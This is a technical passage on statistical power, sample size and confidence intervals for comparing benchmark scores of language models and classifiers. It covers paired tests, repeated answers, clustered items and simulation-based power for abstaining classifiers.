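For right-or-wrong scores, the share of discordant items alone gives a good approximation of the minimum detectable effect, because Δ² is tiny next to that share. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, uses this approximation in comparing ways to choose which eight frames of a long video a model sees before answering a question about it. In one comparison on 200 questions, two methods disagreed on 35, or 17.5%, so the minimum detectable effect was 2.802 × √(0.175 / 200), or 8.3 points. Across Lin's four comparisons of selection methods at 200 questions, it ranged from 8.3 to 10.4 points. On the full set of 900 questions, it was 4.1 points for one of those comparisons and 4.5 for another in which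 the method also gave the model a transcript of the soundtrack. The reduction is close to the factor of √4.5, or 2.1, that the formula predicts.

Lin warns that a minimum detectable effect is not a significance threshold. In the running example, an observed gap is significant if it exceeds 2.2 points, while the minimum detectable effect is 3.2 points. The observed gap of 3 points is therefore significant even though it is below the minimum detectable effect. Despite the name, the test can detect true gaps smaller than the minimum detectable effect, but it misses them more often. It detects a true gap of 2 points in 42% of samples.

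Lin also examined a gap far below the minimum detectable effect. On all 900 questions, his selection method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points. Of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions that he drew, only 2.8% gave a significant difference, and 36% reversed the sign. The power formula gives about 7% for a true gap of 1.2 points and 200 fresh questions. The measured rate is lower partly because Lin used the exact form of McNemar's test, which is conservative, and partly because subsets of one set of 900 questions vary less than fresh samples would.

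### Why a gap equal to the half-width has 50% power

Some planners skip power and choose the sample size that makes the interval narrow enough. For a half-width of 3 points in the running example, they need (1.96 × 0.359 / 0.03)², or about 551 items. A study of that size will detect a true gap of 3 points only half the time. When the half-width equals the true gap, the interval excludes zero only if the observed gap is larger than the true one, which happens in half of all samples. Reaching 80% power takes about twice as many items (1,126) because the formula for N then uses 1.96 + 0.84 instead of 1.96.

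Metcalfe (2011), in *Holding onto power*, made this objection to the statistician Martin Bland's proposal that medical trials base their size on the width of the confidence interval. After simplifying the interval-based and power-based calculations, he found that the only fundamental difference was that Bland's had no multiplier to raise the power above 50%. Bland also meant the proposal to free researchers from naming the smallest difference that matters. According to Metcalfe it doesn't, because they still have to decide which differences the interval should exclude and guess the true effect on which it will be centred. *Discrimination-based sample size calculations for multivariable prognostic models for time-to-event data* gives the same equivalence for a measure of how well a medical model separates patients by risk. A study that estimates the measure to within 0.2 needs as many patients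 as one that detects a difference of 0.2 with 50% power.

Choosing the sample size by interval width is still reasonable when the purpose is to estimate a gap and no decision depends on whether it is zero. The half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 / 2.80, or 0.7, times the difference that the study detects with 80% power. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* uses this to predict the interval as the observed difference plus or minus 0.7 times that detectable difference. In its example, surgeons who will not accept an interval with a total width of more than 7 points should plan for a true difference of 5 points. A reader of a published table can divide the half-width of the interval by 0.7 to get the minimum detectable effect. For models A and B, that is 2.23 / 0.7, or 3.2 points.

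In the comparison of Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, the observed gap was 0.46 points and the half-width of the interval was 0.455. If the true gap is also 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 items would give a significant result about half the time. Kotawala puts N* for this pair at 20,255, again about twice the number of items.

### An interval that assumes only bounded scores

The formula for N* depends on the normal approximation and on an estimate of σ_D. An analyst who trusts neither can build an interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the items be independent and the scores bounded. The probability that the observed gap is more than h away from the true gap, in either direction, is at most 2 × exp(−N × h² / 2). Setting this to 5% gives the half-width:

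h = √(2 × ln 40 / N) = 2.716 / √N

With 1,000 items the half-width is 8.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the usual interval. The observed gap of 3 points would have an interval from −5.6 to 11.6, so the analyst could not reject "no difference".

To guarantee 80% power, the analyst applies the inequality a second time. The interval misses the gap when the observed gap is below h, which means it has fallen short of the true gap by at least Δ − h. The probability of that is at most 20% if Δ − h is √(2 × ln 5 / N), or 1.794 / √N. Adding the two distances gives

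Δ = (2.716 + 1.794) / √N

N = (4.510 / 0.03)² ≈ 22,600 items

That is 20 times the 1,126 items of the usual calculation. Most of the difference, a factor of 7.7, arises because the inequality does not use σ_D, which is 0.359 in the running example, and has to allow for its largest possible value, 1. The remaining factor of 2.6 arises because the inequality has to hold for every bounded distribution, including ones with heavier tails than the normal curve.

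The guarantee also overstates the sample size that the Hoeffding interval requires in practice. With the running example's σ_D, a test based on the interval would reach 80% power at about 10,100 items and would almost always detect the gap at 22,600. The sample size to plan for depends on whether the analyst needs a proven minimum or only a good estimate.

The Hoeffding interval requires more items, but its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size, with no approximation. This guarantee is most valuable on small test sets, where the normal approximation is doubtful, but there the interval is too wide to be of much use. With 100 items, its half-width is 27 points. With 1,000 or more items, the normal approximation is usually good enough, and the Hoeffding interval is wider mainly because it allows for a σ_D of 1. That would require the two models to disagree on every item, whereas models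 A and B disagree on 13%.

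## What sets the width of the interval: pairing, repeated answers and clustered items

The half-width of the interval is 1.96 × σ_D / √N, so halving σ_D narrows it as much as quadrupling the number of items. In the running example σ_D² is 0.1291. It depends on how often the two models succeed and fail on the same items, and on how many answers each model gives per item. Dividing by √N is correct only if the items are independent draws, and in many benchmarks they are not.

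### Pairing

For any two scores,

σ_D² = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. For right-or-wrong scores it is the share of items that both models get right, minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated. In the running example that is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.104, so

σ_D² = 0.16 + 0.1771 − 2 × 0.104 = 0.1291

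Harder items lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other on each item removes this shared variation.

An analyst who has only the two published accuracies can't compute the covariance and usually leaves it out. The variance is then 0.3371, the standard error rises from 1.14 to 1.84 points, and the interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6. This interval includes zero (p = 0.10), but the paired interval from the same answers, 0.8 to 5.2, does not. At a true gap of 3 points, the unpaired test has 37% power, compared with 75% for the paired test. To reach 80% power, the unpaired test needs about 2,940 items per model, compared with 1,126 shared items for the paired test.

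The unpaired calculation is correct when the models answered different random sets of questions. Miller recommends the paired one whenever the questions are shared, and asks authors to publish the correlation between the two models' scores, because a reader can then recover the paired standard error from the separate ones:

SE(gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

With the running example's correlation of 0.62, this gives 1.14 again. Correlations between frontier models usually range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the smallest significant gap would be 3.01 points at 0.3 and 1.97 points at 0.7. A's 3-point lead would just miss significance at 0.3.

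If the two scores have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, then σ_D² is 2v(1 − ρ), and an unpaired test needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many items as a paired one. Kotawala found a median ratio of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of small open models on four benchmarks, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. This is the saving over a test that ignores the pairing. Kotawala presents it as a saving over Miller's sample-size formula, which he misreads as unpaired. Miller states the formula for a paired analysis and includes the covariance as a term.

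### A factor of two in sample-size calculators

Most power calculators for two percentages are built for two separate samples. An analyst can use one to plan a paired comparison by multiplying the sample size it gives by (1 − ρ), provided the calculation includes the variance of both models, 2v. If it includes only one model's variance, the result is half what it should be.

In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The paired variance is 0.327, so 80% power requires 7.849 × 0.327 / 0.05² = 1,028 items. A formula with a single variance gives 736, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 515. With 515 items, the power is about 51%.

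According to Kotawala, three common tools produce the 736: the formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power, the program G*Power, and the pwr package for the statistics language R. This seems to be wrong for R. Ford's *Getting started with the pwr package* uses the package's two-sample function to compare 55% with 50% and gets 1,565 people per group, which is the two-variance answer (a single variance would give 783). The printed output in UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* also shows the two-variance answer, 568 per group for 5% against 10% at 90% power, where a single variance would give 284. For Kotawala's accuracies, the R function should therefore return about 1,471, and 0.7 times that is 1,030, which is correct up to rounding. An R user would get 736 only by choosing the package's one-sample function.

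Kotawala doesn't claim to have found the mistake in published evaluations. The mistake is easy to check for, because a paired sample size should be close to 7.849 × (share of discordant items) / Δ², whichever tool produced it.

### Repeated answers to the same item

Pairing removes the variation that the models share, but it can't remove answer noise, which is independent between models on the same question. If an analyst runs model A twice on the 1,000 questions, some answers will differ even though every question is equally hard for both runs. The paired differences will therefore have a variance above zero.

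Miller separates the two kinds of noise by splitting each score into the average that the model would reach over endless attempts at that item, and a random remainder. Let ω² be the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' averages. This is the item noise. Let σ_A² and σ_B² be the answer noise of each model, averaged over items. If model A answers each item K_A times and model B answers it K_B times, and the analyst averages the answers before comparing,

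Var(observed gap) = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / N

The required sample size follows as before:

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / Δ²

Repeated answers shrink the last two terms toward zero but do not change ω², so power rises with K only up to a limit set by ω².

The counts in the running example can't show how much of the 0.1291 is answer noise, because each model answered once. Suppose it is 0.09, or 0.045 for each model, with item noise making up the other 0.039. (Running A against itself would then give 9% discordant items.) With 1,000 items, power is:

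| Answers per item from each model | True gap 1 point | True gap 2 points | True gap 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| 2 | 19% | 58% | 91% |
| 5 | 26% | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 30% | 82% | 99% |
| no limit | 35% | 89% | over 99% |

However many times each item is answered, the power to detect a 1-point gap does not exceed 35%, whereas a test set of 4,000 items with one answer each has 42% power.

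The variance is (Kω² + σ²) / (N × K), where σ² is the two models' combined answer noise. For a fixed total number of answers, N × K, it is smallest when each model answers each item once (K = 1). In the table's 2-point column, doubling the items would give 70% power, while doubling the answers per item gives 58%. Repeats make sense when good items are scarce or expensive. If a new item costs r times as much as one answer from each model, the K that minimizes the cost of reaching a given variance is √(r × σ²/ω²). With the split assumed above and r = 40, that is about 10.

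When each model answers 1,000 questions ten times, the analyst needs to average the ten answers to each question and treat the question as the unit. Treating each model's 10,000 answers as independent observations, which they are not, would give a standard error of 0.36 points here instead of the correct 0.69.

Answer noise can be removed altogether on some benchmarks. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or piece of a word), Miller suggests scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct token. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before answering.

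Miller warns against reducing answer noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If a model's chance of being right on true/false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the item-to-item variance of its average score is 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance rounds to 0 or 1 and the variance becomes 1/4. This removes the answer noise but triples the item noise, which repeated answers can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chances run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the model's accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

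### Checking Miller's example

The worked example behind Miller's figure of 969 questions contains an arithmetic slip. The scores he assumes, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a variance of 1/12, and with a correlation of 0.5 their covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, as he says. The paired variance should then be

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12

Miller prints 1/9, which is the value for a correlation of one third. With 1/12, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power requires 7.849 / (12 × 0.0009), or about 727 questions. A copy of the paper's submission history saved in February 2026 lists only the original version of November 2024, so Miller had not corrected the value there by then.

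Miller uses the same 1/9 in a second example, with 198 questions and answer noise of 1/6 for each model. He finds that going from 1 to 10 answers per question cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8, so repeats help slightly more than he says.

His advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions depends much more on the assumption that answers have no noise. If the same two models each give one right-or-wrong answer per question, the variance is 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/12, and detecting the 3-point gap takes about 3,630 questions. With ten answers per question from each model, it takes about 1,020. In his example, 1,000 questions is therefore a reasonable target only for a benchmark that scores probabilities or averages many attempts.

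### How large answer noise is in practice

The most extensive measurements come from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, revised 2026), which compared every pair of models within each benchmark, over 100,000 pairs in all, and estimated item noise, answer noise and their total for each pair. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, answer noise was usually the larger part of the paired variance. Language models are trained on similar data by similar methods, so two models of similar overall ability tend to do badly on the same questions. Pairing therefore cancels most of the item noise, but not the random variation in individual answers.

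On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the analyst neither pairs the results by problem nor averages over repeated answers. Doing both lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

A companion site, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures for SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks in which a model fixes real software problems. The paired standard error is 1.9 points in total and 0.22 from items alone. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a smallest significant gap of 3.7 points with one answer per task and about 0.4 points with unlimited answers. Entries on the public leaderboard contain one answer per task, so the 3.7-point threshold applies to them. The 0.22 is likely to be too low because, according to the site, SWE-bench tasks are clustered and its figures aren't corrected for this.

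Total noise was easier to predict than its parts. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise was the larger part at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, but the total was the same. In Miller's true/false example, too, the total variance with one answer per question is 1/4 at either temperature, and only the split between item and answer noise changes.

Wang's rule of thumb is that the total standard error of the gap between two models is about equal to the standard error of a single model's score. Suppose both models have the same accuracy p and, on any given item, the same chance u of being right. If each answers once, the difference between their scores on that item has variance 2u(1 − u). If u follows a particular U-shaped distribution across items, with most items nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the average of 2u(1 − u) is p(1 − p), which is also the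 variance of one model's per-item score. The real data fit this distribution well.

In the running example the rule gives about 1.3 points, and the true figure is 1.14. It is much less accurate for closely related models, such as the two calme models on MMLU-Pro, where it gives 0.40 points and the paired standard error is 0.16. According to Wang, it also fails for models that score near chance on multiple-choice tests, because guessing makes the noise larger than the rule predicts. The rule is usable when only a published table is available, but with item-level scores it is better to compute σ_D directly.

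Estimating item noise and answer noise separately takes care, because with only a few answers per item, each item's average still contains answer noise. The variance of the differences between the models' averages therefore overstates item noise, and two models with the same chance of answering each item correctly would appear to differ. On 500 mathematics problems with five answers each, Wang's estimate of item noise was off by about 70% until the leftover answer noise was subtracted, and using more problems did not fix the error.

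Rerunning the whole benchmark several times and measuring how much the totals vary is also a poor way to estimate answer noise. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate is about 500 times as variable as one based on the spread of answers within each question. Some published intervals reflect only answer noise, and Wang calls the ones for Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line tasks, incorrect for this reason. By NIST's distinction, they could be right for accuracy on those exact tasks, but they are too narrow for accuracy on tasks of that kind.

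Wang recommends averaging repeated answers for most controlled experiments, but gives two examples where average accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. In the first, model A has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true/false questions and model B has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, even this small difference becomes significant, but a user who asks either model many times and takes the majority answer will get nearly everything right. In the second, A solves every problem 10% of the time, while B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so B has the higher average, 50% to 10%. If the user can check solutions, as with formal proofs, and can make many attempts, A will eventually solve everything and B will stay at 50%.

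### Items that come in clusters

A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may ask one question in ten languages. Models tend to get the items in such a group, or cluster, right or wrong together, so the cluster gives less information than the same number of unrelated items.

The clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences, allows for this. For each item, the analyst takes the paired difference minus the observed gap, adds these deviations up within each cluster, and squares the sum:

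SE² = (1/N²) × Σ over clusters (sum of the cluster's deviations)²

If items within a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel and the variance is close to σ_D² / N. If all m items in each cluster have identical differences, each cluster's sum is m times a single deviation and the variance is m times as large, so the test set gives no more precision than one item per cluster would.

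Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Usual standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (school reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (school maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

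The usual standard error on DROP is too small by a factor of three. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report are probably too narrow. Other intervals in the same report are too wide, because Meta applied the formula for right-or-wrong scores to fractional scores, which vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

The table is for the scores of single models. The penalty for a gap may be smaller, because a passage that is hard for both models drops out of the paired difference. What counts is whether the differences themselves are alike within a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures this: it is about 0 if the differences are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, and therefore also the required number of items:

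design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example came from 200 passages with five questions each. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the interval for the gap widens to 0.4–5.6 points, the power at a true gap of 3 points falls from 75% to 61%, and N* rises from 1,126 to about 1,580. With an ICC of 0.3, the interval includes zero.

Very large clusters can widen the interval even when the correlation within them is tiny. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters of about 859 items and computed the ICC of the paired differences for neighbouring models in the top ten. The median was 0.001, which still gives a design effect of 1.9. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, but the lead was concentrated in certain subjects. Their ICC was 0.036 and the design effect 31.5, which raised N* from 432 items to 13,621,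 more than the benchmark contains.

Whether that correction is appropriate depends on what the reader wants to generalize to. Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper recommends clustering on the unit that was drawn at random, such as the passage. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects were not drawn at random, and a new edition of the test would probably have the same ones. If the reader cares only about those subjects in those proportions, the differences between subjects add no random error, and the usual interval is roughly right. The clustered interval is better if the score is meant to indicate ability across academic subjects in general, though 14 clusters are few to estimate it from. Kotawala presents the calculation as a sensitivity analysis, which seems right.

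Adding questions about the same passages runs into the same kind of limit as repeated answers. With G clusters, the variance of the observed gap is

σ_D² × ((1 − ICC) / N + ICC / G)

and only the first term falls as questions accumulate. With 200 passages and an ICC of 0.1, the standard error can't go below 0.8 points, however many questions each passage has, and the power for a true gap of 1 point stays below 24%. New passages reduce both terms. Miller also advises anyone who estimates these variances from part of a benchmark to draw whole clusters, because a scattering of single questions would contain too few from the same passage to show how strongly they are related.

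## Measuring power by simulation: classifiers that may decline to answer

The power formula works when the analyst can write down the standard error before collecting data, as with a difference in accuracy, where the standard error is σ_D / √N. In other comparisons the standard error depends on models that the analyst must fit to the test data, and no formula reliably predicts how well they will fit with 400 or 800 items. The analyst can then measure power by generating artificial test sets with a known true gap and counting how often the interval excludes zero.

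### The recipe

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the procedure as a short algorithm for research on language processing. For models A and B from the running example, it has five steps:

1. Choose a process that generates scores with a known true gap. Here each item has an 8% chance that only A gets it right, a 5% chance that only B does, and an 87% chance of a tie, so the true gap is 3 points.
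2. Draw a test set of the planned size, say 1,000 items.
3. Build the 95% interval exactly as for real data, and record whether it excludes zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The share of intervals that exclude zero is the estimated power.
5. Do all of this again for other gaps and other sample sizes, including a gap of zero.

The result for this case should be close to the formula's 75%. Card and colleagues count a rejection only if it favours the better model, which matters only when power is very low.

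Step 5 includes a gap of zero to check the error rate. If A alone is right on 6.5% of the items and B alone is right on another 6.5%, the interval should exclude zero in about 5% of the simulated test sets. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a tutorial for medical statisticians, advises caution about any power figure from a test that fails this check. The tutorial also warns that, in the first step, redrawing items from a real test set means sampling from a population with exactly that test set's gap, even if the gap was not significant. Redrawing from the 1,000 items of the running example therefore simulates a true gap of 3 points, so it can't be used for the check at zero. The analyst can get a gap of zero by swapping the two models' scores on each drawn item with a probability of one half.

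The gap in step 1 is a guess, and an analyst who bases it on a small pilot study may well overestimate it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore shrinks the pilot effect and simulates again. With the full effect, 524 attack sequences gave 96% power. With three quarters of that effect, the same number gave 79%, which matches the power formula's prediction. With half, 1,310 sequences gave 87%, and with a quarter, no sample size in the tested range was adequate. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, similarly varies the other inputs by repeating its simulation over a grid of assumed averages and spreads.

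### The error in a simulated power

A simulated power is an estimate from a sample of test sets. Its standard error has the same form as that of an accuracy, with the power in place of p and the number of simulated test sets in place of N. The standard error is largest when the power is 50%, where it is 3.5 points with 200 simulated test sets, 1.6 points with 1,000 and 0.5 points with 10,000. For a rejection rate of 5% and 1,000 test sets it is 0.7 points, so a rejection rate of 6% in a check at a gap of zero does not suggest a problem, but 8% does.

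Researchers often leave this error out. The 2017 tutorial reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of the journal *Statistics in Medicine*, and 93 did not mention it. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) does report it, defining power as the chance of recovering the right ranking of systems. Its 300 simulations gave a power of 87.0% for a sample size of 60 (interval 83.0% to 90.7%) and 92.0% for a sample size of 80 (interval 89.0% to 95.0%). Both intervals contain the 90% target, so 300 simulations were too few to show which of the two sizes reaches it.

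### Classifiers that hide some of their answers

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies the recipe to a problem where the standard error is hard to predict. An abstaining classifier may decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose two companies each offer a free image classifier that abstains on some images and a paid version that answers on all of them. A customer wants to know which paid version is better, but sees only the free versions' answers.

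Accuracy on the answered items can mislead a customer choosing between classifiers. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers, here called C and D. On the easy half of the inputs, both always answer and are always right. On the hard half, both abstain 80% of the time, and when they answer, C is right 80% of the time and D 60%. With 100 inputs, each answers 60. C gets 58 of them right (96.7%) and D gets 56 (93.3%), a difference of 3.3 points. If neither had abstained, C would have scored 90% and D 80%, a difference of 10 points.

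Choe and colleagues call these last two figures counterfactual scores. A classifier's counterfactual score is the average score it would get over the whole population of inputs if it could not abstain. The true gap is the difference between the two scores, and an evaluator can estimate it from the visible answers if two conditions hold.

The first is that scores are missing at random. Among inputs that look the same, the ones the classifier answers must not be systematically easier for it than the ones it skips. This holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the classifier then has no access to the correct label when it decides whether to answer.

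The second condition, positivity, is harder to meet. It requires that every input have at least some minimum chance of getting an answer. If a classifier always abstains on a certain kind of image, no amount of data can show how it would do on such images, and it could be arbitrarily bad at them. Many real classifiers violate positivity because they abstain by a fixed rule, such as whenever their confidence is below 80%. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to give auditors a version that answers a small random share of the inputs it would otherwise skip.

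### The doubly robust estimator

The estimator replaces each item's score, which may be hidden, with a value that the evaluator can always compute:

value = m(X) + (answered / q(X)) × (S − m(X))

X is the input and S is the classifier's score on it. "Answered" is 1 if the classifier answered and 0 if it abstained, so the calculation never uses a hidden S. The evaluator fits two models to the test data: m(X) predicts the score, and q(X) predicts the chance that the classifier answers. The first term is the predicted score for every item, including the skipped ones. The second term corrects that prediction on the items where the true score is visible. Dividing by q(X) makes each answered item also stand in for similar items that the classifier skipped. On the hard half of the example, where C answers one time in five, each answered item counts five times.

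The estimate is the average of these values. It is called doubly robust because it is right if either of the two models is right. The imaginary classifier C, with its true score of 90%, shows this:

| Predicted score m(X) | Predicted chance of an answer q(X) | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|
| right: 100% on easy inputs, 80% on hard | right: 100% and 20% | 90% |
| right | wrong: 60% everywhere | 90% |
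| wrong: 96.7% everywhere | right | 90% |
| wrong | wrong | 96.7% |

In the third row the average prediction is 96.7%. The correction adds 1.7 points for the 50 easy items, where the classifier did better than predicted, and subtracts 8.3 points for the ten hard items it answered, where it did worse and each item counts five times. The result is 90%.

In practice neither model is exactly right, but the estimate is good if the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. Each model's error may therefore shrink fairly slowly. The evaluator also has to avoid judging an item with a model that was fitted to it, so Choe and colleagues split the test set into parts, fit the models on all but one part, apply them to the remaining part, and repeat this for each part.

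To compare C and D, the evaluator subtracts D's value from C's on each item, builds the usual interval from these differences and rejects "no difference" when the interval excludes zero. Choe and colleagues also give a wider interval that stays valid even if the evaluator checks the results repeatedly as data arrive.

### Coverage before power

The first simulation tests whether the interval contains the true gap as often as it should. Each of 2,000 inputs is a random point in a unit square. The correct label depends on which side of a diagonal line the point lies, except that 15% of the labels are flipped at random. Classifier C uses the correct line and classifier D uses a curved boundary. Both abstain 80% of the time near their own boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere. Without abstentions, C scores 86% and D scores 74%. On answered items alone, C scores 86% and D scores 81%.

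Choe and colleagues drew 1,000 such test sets and compared the doubly robust interval with two simpler ones, one using only the predicted scores m(X) and the other only the weights 1/q(X). They fitted the models three ways, with a linear learner, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a "super learner" that combines several methods. The table shows how often each 95% interval missed the true gap, with its average width in brackets.

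| Learner | Predictions only | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% (0 points) | 76% (9 points) | 100% (4 points) |
| Random forest | 64% (2 points) | 14% (13 points) | 5% (7 points) |
| Super learner | 91% (1 point) | 3% (12 points) | 5% (6 points) |

The intervals from predictions alone are the narrowest, but they miss the true gap in 64 to 100% of runs. The earlier rule that shorter intervals give more power applies only to intervals with correct coverage. Counting rejections would not reveal this problem, because an interval can exclude zero and still miss the true gap. Among the methods with correct coverage, the doubly robust interval with a super learner is half as wide as the interval from weights alone, which would need about four times as many items to match that width.

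The doubly robust interval also fails completely with linear learners. Double robustness protects against one wrong model, but here both are wrong, because neither the chance of an answer nor the expected score is a linear function of the input.

When only one of the two models is wrong, the protection can be large. Huang, Wu and Zeng (2024), in *Pseudo-Empirical Likelihood Methods for Causal Inference*, simulated estimating a treatment's effect when the treated and untreated groups are not random, which is the same mathematical problem. In one setting with a wrong model of who gets the treatment, 95% intervals based on weights alone contained the true effect in 75.5% of samples of 100 people, 60.4% of samples of 200 and 31.4% of samples of 400. Coverage fell because the estimate was more than a third too low and the intervals narrowed around it as the samples grew. Doubly robust intervals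 with the same wrong model contained the true effect in 92 to 94% of samples, because their second model was right.

### The power experiment

For the power experiment, Choe and colleagues kept the square, the flipped labels and the abstentions, and gave D a straight boundary parallel to C's but shifted, with larger shifts making D worse. They used eleven shifts from 0 to 0.5, which by their figures correspond to gaps of 0 to 27 points, and test sets of 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 items. For each of the 44 combinations they drew 1,000 test sets, ran the test with the super learner, and counted the rejections. This took 88 minutes on a machine with 128 processor cores, whereas Card and colleagues' simpler simulations take minutes on a laptop. The rejection rate rose toward one as either the gap or the sample size grew with the other held fixed.

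Choe and colleagues show the results as curves, and the power formula can estimate points on them. An interval 6 points wide at 2,000 items corresponds to a standard error of 3 / 1.96 = 1.53 points. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, so it would be 3.4 points at 400 items and 1.2 at 3,200. For a shift of 0.05, Choe and colleagues list a gap of 4.5 points, which the formula converts to a power of roughly 26% at 400 items and 96% at 3,200.

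The listed gap is probably too large, however, and geometry gives the exact one. C and D disagree only in the strip between their boundaries, which for a shift s covers s − s²/2 of the square. In that strip C is right 85% of the time and D 15%, so the true gap is

Δ = 0.7 × (s − s²/2)

For s = 0.05 this is 3.4 points instead of 4.5. For shifts of 0.30 and 0.35 it is 17.9 and 20.2 points, while the published list has 18.0 and 18.1. The listed gaps look like estimates from random samples, although the recipe calls for the known value. This moves some points sideways on the published curves by up to about 2 points but doesn't change their shape. With the exact gaps, the estimated power is:

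| Shift | True gap | 400 items | 800 items | 1,600 items | 3,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 3.4 points | 17% | 29% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 6.7 points | 49% | 78% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 12.6 points | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These are estimates from the formula, not simulation results. They use the interval width from the earlier experiment, where D was a different classifier, and that width is rounded to 6 points. The 81% would be 87% if the width were 5.5 points and 74% if it were 6.5.

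By the same arithmetic, if C and D answered everything, a shift of 0.05 would make 4.9% of the items discordant, and detecting the 3.4-point gap with 80% power would take about 320 items. With the abstentions it takes about 3,200. Abstentions require more items because complete scores cancel exactly wherever the two classifiers give the same answer, but when one abstains, the evaluator compares a real score with a predicted one. Near the boundary, the few visible scores also count five times each.

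### Weaknesses of the study

With 1,000 runs per point, the simulation error is at most 1.6 percentage points, too small to affect the overall pattern. The choice of simulated conditions matters more. At a shift of zero, C and D are the same classifier with the same abstention rule, so any bias in their scores cancels, on average, in the difference between them. This makes the check at a gap of zero easy to pass. A harder check would use two equally accurate classifiers that abstain on different inputs.

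The simulation also gives the evaluator information that a real one might lack. Every input has at least a 20% chance of an answer, and Choe and colleagues use that figure to limit the estimated probabilities. A real evaluator would know the minimum only if the vendor had agreed to it. The 2017 tutorial lists confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator as a pitfall of simulation. The 20% minimum used for the power curves is also at the edge of the region where the method works. When Choe and colleagues lowered it in another experiment, even the intervals from the better learners began to miss the true gap more than 5% of the time.

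Choe and colleagues also tested the method on 5,000 real images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 test set. They scored the classifiers with a form of the Brier score that rewards accurate probabilities and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. In two of the three comparisons, the classifiers were identical except for their abstention rules, so the true gap was zero by construction. The intervals, −0.005 to 0.018 and −0.014 to 0.008, both contained zero. In the third comparison, the classifiers themselves differed, and the interval was −0.051 to −0.028. The gap computed from all the predictions, including the hidden ones, was −0.029, just inside that interval.

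Choe and colleagues say the first two intervals confirm that there is no difference, but, as with the Winogrande pair, an interval that includes zero can't confirm that. *BudgetBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing memory strategies in language-model agents, warns against the same reading. The first interval's half-width of 0.0115 implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.016, and a true gap of 0.01 would go undetected about 60% of the time. Choe and colleagues know the classifiers are equal because they built them that way. An evaluator who didn't know this would need an equivalence test.

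The first of these comparisons also violates the positivity condition, since both classifiers abstain according to a fixed threshold. Choe and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the interval was right because the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and score about equally on them. All three comparisons used linear learners, which failed in every run of the simulation. Here they worked on 512 features from a trained image network instead of two raw coordinates, so they may have done much better, but one interval per comparison can't show how often such intervals cover the truth.

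### A related case that has a formula

A formula is available when the missing scores are a random subset that the evaluator chose. Suppose experts have to grade the answers of two models, and grading is expensive. An automatic judge, such as another language model, can grade everything cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In its basic form it estimates an average as

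(average of the judge's grades on N items without expert grades) + (average of expert grade minus judge's grade on n items with both)

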